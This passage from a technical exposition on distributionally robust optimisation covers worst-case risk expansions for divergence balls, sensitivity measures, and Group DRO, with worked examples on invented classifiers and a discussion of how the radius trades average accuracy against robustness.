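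Most of the gap between 0.180 and 0.195 comes from skewness, the tendency of losses to have a longer tail on one side. He and Lam (2021), in *Higher-Order Expansion and Bartlett Correctability of Distributionally Robust Optimization*, work out the next two terms for a general smooth f. Their purpose is to build confidence intervals from the best and worst cases over a shrinking ball around the sample, and the extra terms show how to adjust the radius so that the intervals cover the truth more accurately. They write the radius as q/(2n). In terms of δ, the term after the leading one is, for an expected loss,

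−(δ/3) · f'''(1)/f''(1)² · μ₃/σ²

where μ₃ = E_p[(ℓ − R)³] is the third central moment. The Pearson function is quadratic, so its third derivative is zero and the term vanishes, as it must if the formula is exact. The KL function has f'''(1) = −1, which gives

R_δ(θ) = R + √(2δ) σ + (δ/3) · μ₃/σ² + smaller terms

For KL, the term can also be derived directly from the exponential weights. To third order in λ, log E_p[exp(λℓ)] is λR + λ²σ²/2 + λ³μ₃/6. Its derivative is the reweighted risk, R + λσ² + λ²μ₃/2, and the divergence is λ²σ²/2 + λ³μ₃/3. Setting the divergence equal to δ, solving for λ and substituting into the reweighted risk gives both terms.

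For classifier A, μ₃ = 0.00247 and μ₃/σ² = 0.220, so at δ = 0.25 the extra term is 0.018. The table compares the approximations with the exact values.

| KL radius | Matching Pearson radius | Pearson worst case (KL leading term) | With skewness term | Exact KL worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.126 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.180 | 0.198 | 0.195 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.211 | 0.248 | 0.238 |
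| 1 | 2 | 0.255 | 0.328 | 0.301 |

At a radius of 0.25, adding the skewness term removes most of the leading term's error. At a radius of 1, the estimate with both terms is 0.027 too high, a smaller error than the leading term's shortfall of 0.046. The next term in He and Lam's expansion involves the fourth moment and lowers the estimate at 0.25 from 0.198 to 0.194. The ratio of the skewness term to the leading term is a quick check on whether the leading term is enough. It equals √(2δ)/6 times the skewness coefficient μ₃/σ³. Classifier A has a coefficient of 2.1, so at δ = 0.25 the skewness term is about a quarter of the leading term.

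If the losses are normally distributed, all terms beyond the leading one are zero, so R + √(2δ) σ is exact for KL at every radius. Kuhn and colleagues solve such a case, with a linear loss, and obtain the multiplier σ/√(2δ), which is 1/λ in the notation above.

The choice of divergence matters most when losses are positively skewed, as they are for a model that does very badly on one small group. KL penalises concentrating weight on a few groups less than Pearson does, because t log t grows much more slowly than (t − 1)² when t is large. Putting all the weight on a group with share p gives a KL divergence of log(1/p). For classifier A's worst group this is 2.30, which rescales to a Pearson radius of 4.6, about half the 9 that the Pearson divergence requires. For a group with a share of 1%, the KL divergence is 4.6, which rescales to a Pearson radius of 9.2, while the Pearson divergence is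 99. A modeller who moves from Pearson to KL and rescales the radius by f''(1) therefore gets nearly the same protection against small shifts but much more against a shift towards a rare group.

The exponential also makes the expansion more likely to fail for KL when the loss has no upper limit. If E_p[exp(λℓ)] is infinite for every positive λ, as it is for a log-normal loss, the worst-case risk over a KL ball is infinite at every positive radius, so the expansion fails even though R and σ are finite. For the Pearson ball, a finite variance keeps the worst case finite. An infinite worst case cannot be detected from a sample alone, because the estimate from any finite sample is finite.

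Small-radius expansions are also useful when the worst-case problem is hard to solve exactly, as it is for simulated systems driven by many independent random inputs. Lam's *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (2013) develops these expansions for KL balls around the input distributions. The coefficients measure how much the output can worsen when the input model is slightly wrong.

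### Charging for divergence instead of capping it

Many papers use a penalised form of the problem, in which the adversary may choose any distribution but pays for its distance from p:

max E_p[wℓ] − (1/β) E_p[f(w)] over all w ≥ 0 with E_p[w] = 1

The penalty parameter β plays the part of the radius. At β = 0 the charge is infinite and only p is possible, and a larger β makes divergence cheaper. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, give the small-β expansion for a reward to be maximised. For a loss it becomes

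R(θ) + β σ(θ)²/(2f''(1)) + smaller terms

so the second term is now the variance, where the capped form has the standard deviation.

To derive it, we again write w = 1 + u. The adversary maximises E_p[uℓ] minus a penalty of about f''(1) E_p[u²]/(2β), so the best choice is u = β(ℓ − R)/f''(1). This raises the expected loss by βσ²/f''(1), and the penalty cancels exactly half of this increase, leaving βσ²/(2f''(1)). In an appendix to their later work on robustness measures, Gotoh and colleagues report the sensitivity of the penalised problem as σ²/f''(1), without the 2, because they define it from the expected loss under the worst weights, before subtracting the penalty.

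The worst weights in the capped problem have the same form, so the two parameters correspond. The divergence of the penalised weights is about β²σ²/(2f''(1)), and setting this equal to δ gives

β ≈ √(2δ f''(1))/σ(θ)

For the Pearson divergence, the relation is exactly β = 2√δ/σ as long as no weight needs clipping. For classifier A at δ = 0.5, this gives β = 13.3. The worst weights raise its risk from 0.105 to 0.180 in both forms, but the penalised objective is 0.142 because it subtracts a penalty of 0.5/13.3 = 0.037. For KL, the relation is approximate, and at δ = 0.25 it gives β = 6.67, while the true value is the λ = 4.94 found above.

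The radius that corresponds to a given β depends on σ, so it differs between models. At β = 13.3, the adversary uses a Pearson radius of 0.125 against a model with half of A's σ, which is a quarter of the radius used against A. During training, the effective radius shrinks as the learner evens out the losses. If the learner and the adversary reach an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing only their own choice, the trained model also solves the capped problem for a radius equal to the divergence of the worst-case weights for that model. The modeller knows this radius only after training.

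β also depends on the units of the loss, whereas the radius δ does not. If the modeller measures the loss in percentage points instead of fractions, β has to fall by a factor of 100 to keep the same weights. A published δ is therefore easier to reuse for a different loss than a published β.

The penalised form is easier to analyse and compute than the capped form. He and Lam remark that expansions are considerably simpler without a divergence constraint. For KL, the whole inner maximisation reduces to (1/β) log E_p[exp(βℓ)], so there is no need to search for a multiplier. The higher-order terms resemble those of the capped form. Gotoh and colleagues report that terms in skewness and a generalised kurtosis come after the variance term, and that they matter little when the penalty parameter is small.

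### Each ambiguity set implies a measure of spread

The standard deviation is the second term for every smooth f-divergence, but other ambiguity sets give other second terms. Gotoh and colleagues' worst-case sensitivity accounts for all of them in one definition:

S(θ) = lim as δ → 0 of (R_δ(θ) − R(θ))/g(δ)

where g(δ) is the rate at which the worst-case risk first grows. If a small reweighting of size t has a divergence proportional to t^k, then g(δ) = δ^(1/k), so the square root for smooth f-divergences is the case k = 2. The other sets below have k = 1 or behave as if they did, and their worst-case risk grows in proportion to δ.

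For total variation, f(t) = |t − 1|, which has a kink at 1 and therefore no second derivative there. The adversary may change the weights by at most δ on average, at the same price for every example. The best use of this budget is to take probability δ/2 from the example or group with the smallest loss and give it to the one with the largest:

R_δ(θ) = R(θ) + δ · (largest loss − smallest loss)/2

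The formula is exact until the best group has no weight left, which for classifier A happens at δ = 1.4. Up to that point the slope is (0.40 − 0.05)/2 = 0.175. The sensitivity depends only on the highest and lowest group error rates, so the middle group's error rate affects only the average risk. The worst group's share of the data doesn't affect the sensitivity, so a worst group that makes up a thousandth of the data counts as much as one that makes up a third. When the reweighting is over single examples, one mislabelled point with a huge loss can determine the whole sensitivity term.

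The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases. Classifier A's CVaR at level 0.9 is 0.40, because its worst tenth is exactly the third group. At level 0.8, the worst fifth contains the third group and half of the second, so the CVaR is 0.275. Gotoh and colleagues consider an adversary who must leave a fraction 1 − δ of the distribution as it is and may place the remaining δ on the worst cases. The weights then lie between 1 − δ and 1 − δ + δ/(1 − α), and

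R_δ(θ) = (1 − δ) R(θ) + δ CVaR_α(θ) = R(θ) + δ (CVaR_α(θ) − R(θ))

The split is exact for every δ from 0 to 1, with no clipping and no higher-order terms. Its sensitivity, CVaR minus the mean, measures how far the bad tail lies above the average, but not how spread out the good cases are.

If the adversary's only constraint is a cap on the weights, w ≤ 1 + δ, the sensitivity depends on the smallest loss rather than the largest. When δ is small, the adversary does best by raising every weight to the cap except those on the smallest losses, which must fall to keep the average weight at 1. The sensitivity is therefore the mean loss minus the smallest loss. The table gives all these measures for classifier A and for a second invented model, whose error rates on the same three groups are 0.08, 0.08 and 0.50.

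| Ambiguity set | Sensitivity | Classifier A | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | σ | 0.106 | 0.126 |
| KL | √2 σ | 0.150 | 0.178 |
| Total variation | (largest − smallest)/2 | 0.175 | 0.210 |
| Mean and CVaR at level 0.9 | CVaR − R | 0.295 | 0.378 |
| Cap on the weights | R − smallest | 0.055 | 0.042 |

Figures can be compared within a row but not between rows, because each set measures δ differently. The second model is more sensitive on every measure except the last, and its average risk is higher, at 0.122 against 0.105. A modeller who protects against all weights up to 3 would still choose it, because its worst-case risk under that cap is 0.206 and A's is 0.215. The model chosen for robustness would then be the one that is wrong half the time on its worst group. Gotoh and colleagues warn that a solution robust for one ambiguity set can be more fragile for another than the solution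 found with no robustness. They recommend choosing the set according to which kind of spread would do harm in the application, and preferring the CVaR mixture when large losses are the concern.

For some uncertainty sets, the decision does not affect the sensitivity. In the newsvendor problem with a Wasserstein ball, Gotoh and colleagues find that the sensitivity is the same for every order quantity between the smallest and largest demand in the data. The robust order is therefore the same as the ordinary one over a large range of radii.

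*Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) extends the definition to Bayesian models, which describe an unknown parameter by a probability distribution, the posterior. The adversary has two budgets, one for changing the distribution of outcomes at each parameter value and one for changing the posterior. For small budgets, the worst-case expected loss is roughly the original expected loss plus a sensitivity term for each budget. This resembles the case of groups, with parameter values in place of groups and posterior probabilities in place of group shares.

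The direction of the error also depends on the ambiguity set. Gotoh and colleagues' original paper on worst-case sensitivity observes that the worst-case risk is a concave function of δ. If its initial increase is proportional to δ, it never rises above its tangent at δ = 0, so R + δS is an upper bound at every radius. For the Pearson ball, R + √δ σ is also an upper bound, by the Cauchy-Schwarz argument. For a KL ball, R + √(2δ) σ need not be an upper bound, because a function that is concave in δ can still curve upwards when plotted against √δ. Classifier A's risk does this at small radii, where the exact KL values exceed R + √(2δ) σ. So for a model with a small, badly served group, the mean-plus-deviation formula can understate the worst case under KL, but not under Pearson.

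## Sensitivity over single examples and over groups

When a classifier is judged by its error rate and the adversary can reweight single examples, the modeller cannot accept a higher average risk in return for a lower sensitivity, even where the formula that suggests this trade-off, R + √δ σ, is exact. The trade-off is possible if the adversary can change only the shares of groups, but the modeller then has to decide what the groups are.

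### The 0-1 loss over single examples

Under the 0-1 loss, the average risk R is the error rate, and the standard deviation of the loss is √(R(1 − R)). With the Pearson divergence, the worst-case risk is therefore

R_δ = R + √(δ R(1 − R)) for R ≤ 1/(1 + δ)

and 1 for any higher error rate. At R = 1/(1 + δ), the square root equals δ/(1 + δ) and the sum is exactly 1.

The sensitivity term does not always rise with the error rate, since it peaks at R = 0.5 and then falls. The sum, however, rises all the way to 1. Its derivative with respect to R is

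1 + √δ (1 − 2R)/(2√(R(1 − R)))

which is positive for R ≤ 1/2. If R lies between 1/2 and 1/(1 + δ), then √δ is less than √((1 − R)/R). The second term is negative there, but its size is less than (2R − 1)/(2R), which is below 1, so the derivative is still positive.

| Error rate | Worst case, δ = 0.25 | Worst case, δ = 1 | Worst case, δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.159 | 0.268 | 0.486 |
| 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.400 | 0.700 |
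| 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.529 | 0.758 | 1 |

Ranking classifiers by worst-case risk is therefore the same as ranking them by accuracy, except that all classifiers with a worst-case risk of 1 are tied. Two classifiers with the same error rate always have the same sensitivity, so a modeller can never trade a few extra errors for lower sensitivity.

In their Theorem 1, Hu and colleagues prove this for every f-divergence. A classifier whose worst-case risk is below 1 has a lower worst-case risk than another classifier exactly when its average risk is lower. If its worst-case risk is 1, every classifier with the same or a higher error rate also has a worst-case risk of 1. The proof needs no formula for the worst case. Because f is convex, the adversary can reach the worst case by giving all the errors one weight and all the correct answers another. Suppose the adversary can raise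 an error rate of 10% to at most 25%. Raising 12% to 25% takes weights closer to 1, which give a smaller divergence, so the adversary can go beyond 25% and stay within the ball.

The theorem also holds for a sample, so a modeller who picks the regularisation strength with the lowest worst-case 0-1 risk will pick the one with the lowest ordinary error rate.

### Surrogate losses and the training-optimal decision

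A surrogate loss depends on how confident the classifier is as well as on whether it is right, so two classifiers with the same error rate can differ in sensitivity. Theorem 2 of Hu and colleagues gives conditions under which this extra freedom still leaves the predicted labels unchanged:

- The function f is differentiable.
- The learner knows p exactly and can use any measurable function as its model.
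- The loss is classification-calibrated, which means that minimising its average yields the Bayes optimal classifier, the one that predicts the most probable label for every input.
- The loss treats the classes symmetrically, as the logistic, hinge, exponential and cross-entropy losses do.

Under these conditions, the classifier with the lowest worst-case risk predicts the same labels as the Bayes optimal classifier for p wherever the worst-case distribution has positive probability. For inputs given zero weight, at least one minimiser also predicts the Bayes optimal labels. With KL there are no such inputs, because every weight is positive.

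A learner this flexible fits each input separately, so making some inputs more common has no effect on its predictions. The adversary can change a prediction only by changing the proportions of the labels at that input. Suppose that 60% of patients with certain symptoms have flu and 40% have a cold. To make "cold" the better prediction, the adversary would have to give the cold cases enough extra weight to become the majority. But a classifier that favours "cold" has larger losses on the flu cases, so the adversary would gain by moving weight back to them. This would not increase the divergence, because it makes the weights more equal.

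The adversary can therefore push the proportions to 50:50 but no further. If these patients were the whole population, a Pearson radius of 0.042 would be enough to do this. The classifier's scores for the two labels are then tied, which the proof does not cover. Robust training makes this classifier less confident about ambiguous inputs, but it does not make it score the other label higher.

### Steeper losses and outliers

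Real models cannot fit every input separately, so reweighting the inputs does change them. Theorem 3 of Hu and colleagues deals with this case. It covers a finite sample, a differentiable loss and any model that has a single real-valued output ŷ and is differentiable in its parameters, including neural networks. If θ* is a stationary point of the worst-case training loss, it is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a "steeper" loss:

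∂ℓ_steep/∂ŷ = h(ℓ) · ∂ℓ/∂ŷ

where h is non-negative, non-decreasing and not constant. The function h is simply the adversary's weight. Since that weight depends on an example only through its loss, one can absorb it into the loss function.

For the Pearson divergence without clipping, h(ℓ) = 1 + √δ (ℓ − R)/σ. Integrating gives

ℓ_steep = (1 − √δ R/σ) ℓ + √δ ℓ²/(2σ)

with R and σ fixed at their values for the trained model, so nobody could write this loss down before training. For KL, the weight is proportional to exp(λℓ), and so is the steeper loss. Take the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the score multiplied by the label (+1 or −1) and is negative for an error. If λ happens to be 1, the steeper loss is 1 + e^(−m), which is the exponential loss plus a constant.

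This change matters a great deal for a mislabelled example. At a margin of −5, the slope of the logistic loss has size 0.99, about twice its size at the decision boundary. The slope of the exponential loss has size 148, compared with 1 at the boundary, so one mislabelled example can influence the model as much as 148 examples at the boundary.

Hu and colleagues also show that a steeper version of a convex, calibrated margin loss remains convex and calibrated if the adversary gives positive weight to examples on the decision boundary. This condition always holds for KL. For Pearson, it fails if the radius is so large that the clipping threshold exceeds the loss at the boundary. When the condition holds, robust training is equivalent to ordinary training with another standard loss, and its target is still the best classifier for the training distribution. They conclude that the steeper loss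 does more harm than good in classification. In their experiments, example-level robust training never had a lower average error rate than ordinary training.

This conclusion goes somewhat further than the theorems. Training a linear model with different calibrated losses can give different decision boundaries, and the steeper loss may give the better one for a hard minority. In defense of the example-level ball, Duchi and Namkoong note that it needs no group labels, and they report lower losses on difficult subpopulations with a moderate drop in average performance. The theorems do not rule out such gains, but they imply that the guarantee is weak when performance is measured by error rate. A Pearson ball of radius 9 contains every group with a share of at least one tenth, so its worst-case risk bounds the error rate on each such group. For classifier A, whose average risk is 0.105, this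 bound is 1, although the error rate on its worst group is 0.40.

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) gives direct evidence that outliers harm robust training. It trained a small neural network on COMPAS, a data set for predicting reoffending, with 5,049 training examples. Two robust methods, one based on CVaR and one on the chi-square ball, had lower and much less stable test accuracy than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst of four demographic groups. The paper then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss under an ordinarily trained model, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. On the remaining data, both robust methods became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the labels in this cleaned set hurt the robust methods badly but barely affected ordinary training.

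The label-flipping result is more convincing, because removing the hardest fifth of a data set may also remove genuine but difficult cases. *Contextures* (2025), which returns to this experiment, acknowledges that not all the removed points are outliers. The remedy in *DORO* is to ignore a chosen fraction of the highest losses at each step and compute the worst-case risk over the rest. This improved both robust methods on the original data. But the fraction has to be a guess, because mislabelled examples and examples from a neglected group can both have high losses.

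### Regression

Theorem 3 also covers regression, but its meaning is different there because the loss is usually the same in training and in use. Suppose a quantity is 0 in 90% of cases and 10 in the rest, and a model must predict a single number under squared loss. Ordinary training gives the mean, 1. At a Pearson radius of 0.25, the adversary can raise the share of tens to 25%, and the prediction with the lowest worst-case risk is 2.5. Moving from 1 to 2.5 raises the average risk from 9 to 11.25 and lowers the worst-case risk from 21 to 18.75, so the trade-off is in the same loss that applies in use.

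The adversary's reweighting changes the best numerical prediction but not the best label. A classifier choosing between the labels 0 and 10 would predict 0 under both mixes, because a label with a 25% share is still in the minority.

Outliers remain a problem in regression. If the tens in this example are recording errors and the true value is always 0, the robust prediction is 2.5 times as far off as the ordinary one. Hu and colleagues therefore advise taking particular care to keep outliers out of the data before using an f-divergence ball for regression.

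### Letting only the group shares change

Hu and colleagues trace all three theorems to the adversary's freedom to weight every example separately. They instead let the adversary change only the shares of groups, so all examples in a group have the same weight. The adversary can then no longer give a mislabelled example a huge weight of its own, although the example still slightly raises its group's average loss. The sensitivity term becomes the spread of the group risks, which the average risk does not determine.

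Compare classifier A with an invented classifier B on the same three groups, with shares 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Group error rates | 0.05, 0.15, 0.40 | 0.09, 0.12, 0.18 |
| Average risk | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Sensitivity over examples | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| Worst case over examples, δ = 0.5 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| Sensitivity over groups | 0.106 | 0.028 |
| Worst case over groups, δ = 0.5 | 0.180 | 0.125 |

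The variance of the 0-1 loss is the sum of two parts, the variance between groups and the average variance within them:

R(1 − R) = Σ p_z (R_z − R)² + Σ p_z R_z(1 − R_z)

The error rate determines the total, which is 0.094 for both classifiers, but not how much of it lies within groups and how much between them. The between-group part is 12% of the total for A and 0.8% for B, and the group-level sensitivity depends only on this part.

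When the adversary can reweight only whole groups, a less accurate classifier can have a lower worst-case risk. For example, a classifier with an 11.5% error rate on every group makes more mistakes on average than A, but its group-level worst-case risk is 0.115 at every radius, while A's exceeds 0.115 at any radius above 0.009. By Theorem 1, this reversal is impossible when the adversary can reweight single examples.

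### Choosing the groups

In this scheme the user chooses the groups based on knowledge of how the data may change. Hu and colleagues suggest grouping by class label when the frequency of each class may change, or by sub-category when a class is a mixture, such as the types of flu. They also suggest grouping by time or place of collection, reasoning that data gathered in the same circumstances are likely to "share the same destiny" when the distribution shifts.

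Later work on spurious correlations often defines groups by pairs of a label and an attribute. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) describes the standard example, a set of bird photographs called Waterbirds. Most of its waterbirds appear against water, so a model can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, and waterbirds on land are one of the rare groups. The usual method for such data is Group DRO, which minimises the largest group risk. It corresponds to a radius so large that the adversary can put all the weight on any one group.

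Splitting a group can only raise the sensitivity or leave it unchanged. If A's second and third groups are merged, the sensitivity falls from 0.106 to 0.084, because merging averages their error rates of 0.15 and 0.40. If every example is its own group, the sensitivity reaches 0.307 and Theorem 1 applies again. The groups therefore need to be just fine enough to separate the parts of the data whose shares might really change.

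### When the groups are unknown

The most common objection to Group DRO is that it needs a group label for every training and validation example. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that such labels often do not exist in practice. Labels that do exist may mark the wrong groups. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) give the example of COVID-19, where the clinically relevant groups changed with new variants and vaccination.

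They prove that there is always at least one group for which, if it is left out, either ordinary training already solves the reduced Group DRO problem or some solution of that problem does worse on the missing group than ordinary training. This shows that leaving out a group can do harm, but not that it usually does, and their own tests are more encouraging. On chest X-rays, they gave Group DRO only the patients' race and measured accuracy on every combination of race and gender. Accuracy on the worst combination was 69.6%, against 41.7% for ordinary training, while average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 80.9%. This situation is milder than the one in the proof because the hidden groups were subdivisions of the known ones, so their examples still counted in training.

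A common reply to the objection is to infer the groups, usually from the errors of a first model. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, state an assumption under which this works. Let ρ be the share of examples whose spurious attribute agrees with the label, and suppose that the first model predicts the attribute instead of the label with probability 1 − ε. The share of minority examples among its errors is then

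(1 − ε)(1 − ρ)/(ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, their figures for Waterbirds, this share is 72%, although minority examples make up only 5% of the data. The share depends heavily on ε. At ε = 0.2 it is 17%, and most of the supposed minority group consists of ordinary examples that the model happened to get wrong. In their experiments, the method sent 82% of landbirds on water to its branches for hard examples, but only 47% of the minority group in a set of skin-lesion images.

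Inferring groups from errors can also bring back the problem that groups were meant to solve, which is that the worst-case risk ranks models by accuracy. This happens if the two groups are the current model's errors and its correct answers, because the group-level sensitivity is then √(R(1 − R)) again. The groups must therefore stay fixed while a later model trains, so that it can learn to correct the first model's errors, which will include mislabelled examples.

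Many methods that train without group labels still use them to choose their settings. Just Train Twice, which retrains with extra weight on a first model's errors, has a published worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on CelebA, a set of face photographs, when tuned with group labels. Gourabathina and colleagues measured 48.3% without those labels, below the 57.6% of ordinary training. *ProME* (2026) therefore treats model selection as part of the problem, along with constructing training environments to stand in for the missing groups.

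The method Gourabathina and colleagues propose weights each example in proportion to exp(γ(1 − p_y)), where p_y is the probability that a first model gave to the true label. These are the KL adversary's weights for the loss 1 − p_y. This loss lies between 0 and 1, so no example can have more than e^γ times the weight of another, which limits the influence of outliers. The method then makes a small correction to the classifier's outputs. It reached 73.4% on the worst combination in the X-ray test, but they acknowledge that noisy labels can still mislead it.

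### Shifts within a group

The group assumption also rules out any change inside a group. That is least plausible for small groups, where a few examples may represent the group badly and the measured error rate is noisy. If such a group has a high error rate, the adversary gives it a large weight, so an unexpected change inside it has a large effect on the worst-case risk. If the error rate in classifier A's third group rises from 0.40 to 0.50, the average risk rises by 0.010, but the group-level worst-case risk at δ = 0.5 rises by 0.030.

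Two papers from 2025 add a second layer of protection. Jo and colleagues place a Wasserstein ball around each group's distribution, so that the adversary can alter the examples as well as the mix of groups. They avoid an f-divergence ball within each group because it could only reweight the few examples the group already has. They measure distance between the network's internal representations of the inputs, and the adversary cannot change labels. The radius for a group with n_g examples is ε/√n_g, so a group of 25 gets ten times the radius of a group of 2,500.

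Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, also use Wasserstein distance, but they penalize the adversary for it instead of capping it. Their algorithm moves each training example to increase its loss minus a penalty for the distance moved. It then increases the weights of the groups with the highest resulting losses and updates the model.

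Both papers let the group shares vary without limit. If a Pearson radius δ limited the shares instead, the split would still hold with each group risk replaced by its worst case inside the group. The overall worst-case risk would then be the mean of these larger risks plus √δ times their standard deviation. This added protection against shifts within groups requires choosing one more radius, or one for every group.

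### Models that fit the training data perfectly

Even with the right groups, reweighting can also fail because the model is too flexible. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, study every method that repeatedly minimises a weighted average of the training losses, including Group DRO. They first consider linear models with more parameters than examples, trained by gradient descent on squared loss. If the inputs are linearly independent and the training error goes to zero, the final model does not depend on the example weights. This is because each update adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and only one such combination fits all the data exactly. They prove a similar result for very wide neural networks, provided that the example weights converge to positive values.

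A model that fits every training example has R = 0 and σ = 0 on the training set, whether they are computed over examples or over groups. Its worst-case training risk is therefore zero at every radius, in regression as well as classification. On new data, its group risks may still differ widely.

Stopping early or adding a penalty can prevent the perfect fit, but Zhai and colleagues prove that the model stays close to the one ordinary training produces unless the penalty is strong enough to noticeably lower training performance. Group DRO can still work in practice. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* cites reports of large gains in worst-group accuracy when the true group labels are available, but also warns that the method can produce a classifier as biased as one from ordinary training.

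## How the radius trades accuracy for robustness

Where the split is exact, a modeller who minimises the worst-case risk minimises R + √δ σ. The square root of the radius is therefore the largest increase in average risk that the modeller will accept to reduce sensitivity by one unit. At δ = 0.25, √δ is 0.5, so the modeller will accept an extra half a percentage point of average error if it lowers the standard deviation of the group error rates by at least one percentage point.

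Classifier B in the previous section had the same average risk as A, so choosing it involved no sacrifice. From here on, B is a slightly less accurate version, with error rates of 0.10, 0.13 and 0.20 on the same three groups, whose shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Its average risk and sensitivity are

R = 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.116

σ = √(0.7 × 0.016² + 0.2 × 0.014² + 0.1 × 0.084²) = 0.030

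B has 0.011 more average risk and 0.076 less sensitivity than A, so moving from A to B adds 0.146 of average risk per unit of sensitivity removed. B has the lower worst-case risk when √δ exceeds 0.146, that is, when δ exceeds about 0.021.

| δ | Price √δ | Worst-case risk of A | Worst-case risk of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.116 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.116 | 0.119 |
| 0.021 | 0.146 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
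| 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.126 | 0.122 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.180 | 0.137 |

A and B have the same worst-case risk at a small radius, δ = 0.021, where the worst mix for A raises the third group's share only from 10% to 14%. With the KL divergence instead, sensitivity is multiplied by roughly √(2δ), so B has the lower worst-case risk once the radius exceeds about 0.01.

Some papers use the weight on the standard deviation as the parameter to choose, instead of the radius δ. Shida and Ito (2025), in *Explicit Reformulation of Discrete Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, measure the size of a Pearson ball by d = √δ and prove that, if d is small enough, the robust solution also minimises the mean loss plus d times its standard deviation. Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, keep the ball fixed and minimise (1 − a) times the average loss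 plus a times the worst-case loss, with a between 0 and 1. When the worst-case loss is exactly R + √δ σ, where R is the average loss and σ its standard deviation, this mixture equals R + a√δ σ, so setting a = 0.5 has the same effect as dividing δ by four.

### A larger radius never lowers the average risk

Suppose that model 1 has the lowest worst-case risk at the price s₁, and model 2 has the lowest at a higher price s₂. Each model does at least as well as the other at its own price:

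R₁ + s₁σ₁ ≤ R₂ + s₁σ₂

R₂ + s₂σ₂ ≤ R₁ + s₂σ₁

Adding the two inequalities cancels the average risks and leaves (s₂ − s₁)(σ₂ − σ₁) ≤ 0. Since s₂ > s₁, σ₂ cannot exceed σ₁. The first inequality then gives R₂ − R₁ ≥ s₁(σ₁ − σ₂) ≥ 0. Raising the radius therefore never lowers the chosen model's average risk or raises its sensitivity.

The same two inequalities also limit how much accuracy the modeller gives up:

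s₁(σ₁ − σ₂) ≤ R₂ − R₁ ≤ s₂(σ₁ − σ₂)

If the radius rises from 0.04 to 0.16, for example, average risk increases by between 0.2 and 0.4 for each unit that sensitivity falls, whatever the model and the data.

This exchange argument requires the split to be exact for both models at both radii. With groups, the split fails to be exact only if the adversary would have to give some group a negative weight. Reducing the weight of a group with share p to zero takes a Pearson divergence of at least p/(1 − p), so the split is exact for every model up to the value of p/(1 − p) for the smallest group. If that group has a share of 0.1, the split is exact for every model up to δ = 0.11.

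The conclusion can fail beyond the exact range. On the same three groups, suppose model X has error rates of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40, and model Y has 0, 0.35 and 0.35. X has R = 0.130 and σ = 0.090, while Y has R = 0.105 and σ = 0.160. At δ = 1 the worst-case risk is 0.220 for X and 0.265 for Y, so the modeller picks X. At δ = 7 it is 0.368 for X but 0.350 for Y, because Y's error rate is at most 0.35 on any group. Raising the radius from 1 to 7 therefore moves the modeller back to Y, which has the lower average risk and the higher sensitivity.

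The argument also needs the optimiser to find the true minimum. If the two training runs miss their minima by a total of ε, the sensitivity can rise by as much as ε/(s₂ − s₁). For radii of 0.04 and 0.05 and a total error of only 0.001, this bound is 0.042, which is more than B's whole sensitivity. Some reversals are therefore likely when the radii are closely spaced. The guarantee covers R and σ only on the training data, so sampling error can produce further reversals on new data.

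### Which models the radius can reach

If we plot each available model as a point, with sensitivity on the horizontal axis and average risk on the vertical axis, models with equal worst-case risk lie on a straight line with slope −√δ. To minimise the worst-case risk, we slide this line towards the lower left as far as it can go while still touching a point. As δ grows, the line becomes steeper and the points it touches last are further to the left. These points trace the frontier.

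Every model that this procedure finds at a positive radius is Pareto-optimal: no other model improves on its average risk or sensitivity without being worse on the other. But some Pareto-optimal models lie above the straight line joining two other points of the frontier, and no radius selects them. Let classifier C have error rates of 0.07, 0.15 and 0.33, which give R = 0.112 and σ = 0.079. It is more accurate than B on average and less sensitive than A, yet no radius selects it from the three. At the radius where A and B tie, both have a worst-case risk of 0.120 and C has 0.124. A beats C at smaller radii, and B beats C at larger ones.

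A modeller could still find C by minimising the average risk subject to a cap of 0.08 on the sensitivity, but there is seldom much reason to if randomising is acceptable. Tossing a fair coin for each input to decide between A and B gives expected group error rates of 0.075, 0.14 and 0.30, so R = 0.1105 and σ = 0.068, both lower than C's. In general, a mixture's average risk is the average of the two models' risks, and its sensitivity is at most the average of their sensitivities.

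For a strictly convex loss, the frontier has no dents within the exact range. Shida and Ito prove that the worst-case problem then has a single solution at each radius, provided the set of decisions is closed, bounded and convex. This solution moves continuously as the radius grows, so it passes through every intermediate level of sensitivity and cannot jump over a dent. Neural networks lack this property. For classifiers of any kind, a model on the frontier for cross-entropy also need not be on the frontier for error rates.

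### Why a little robustness is cheap

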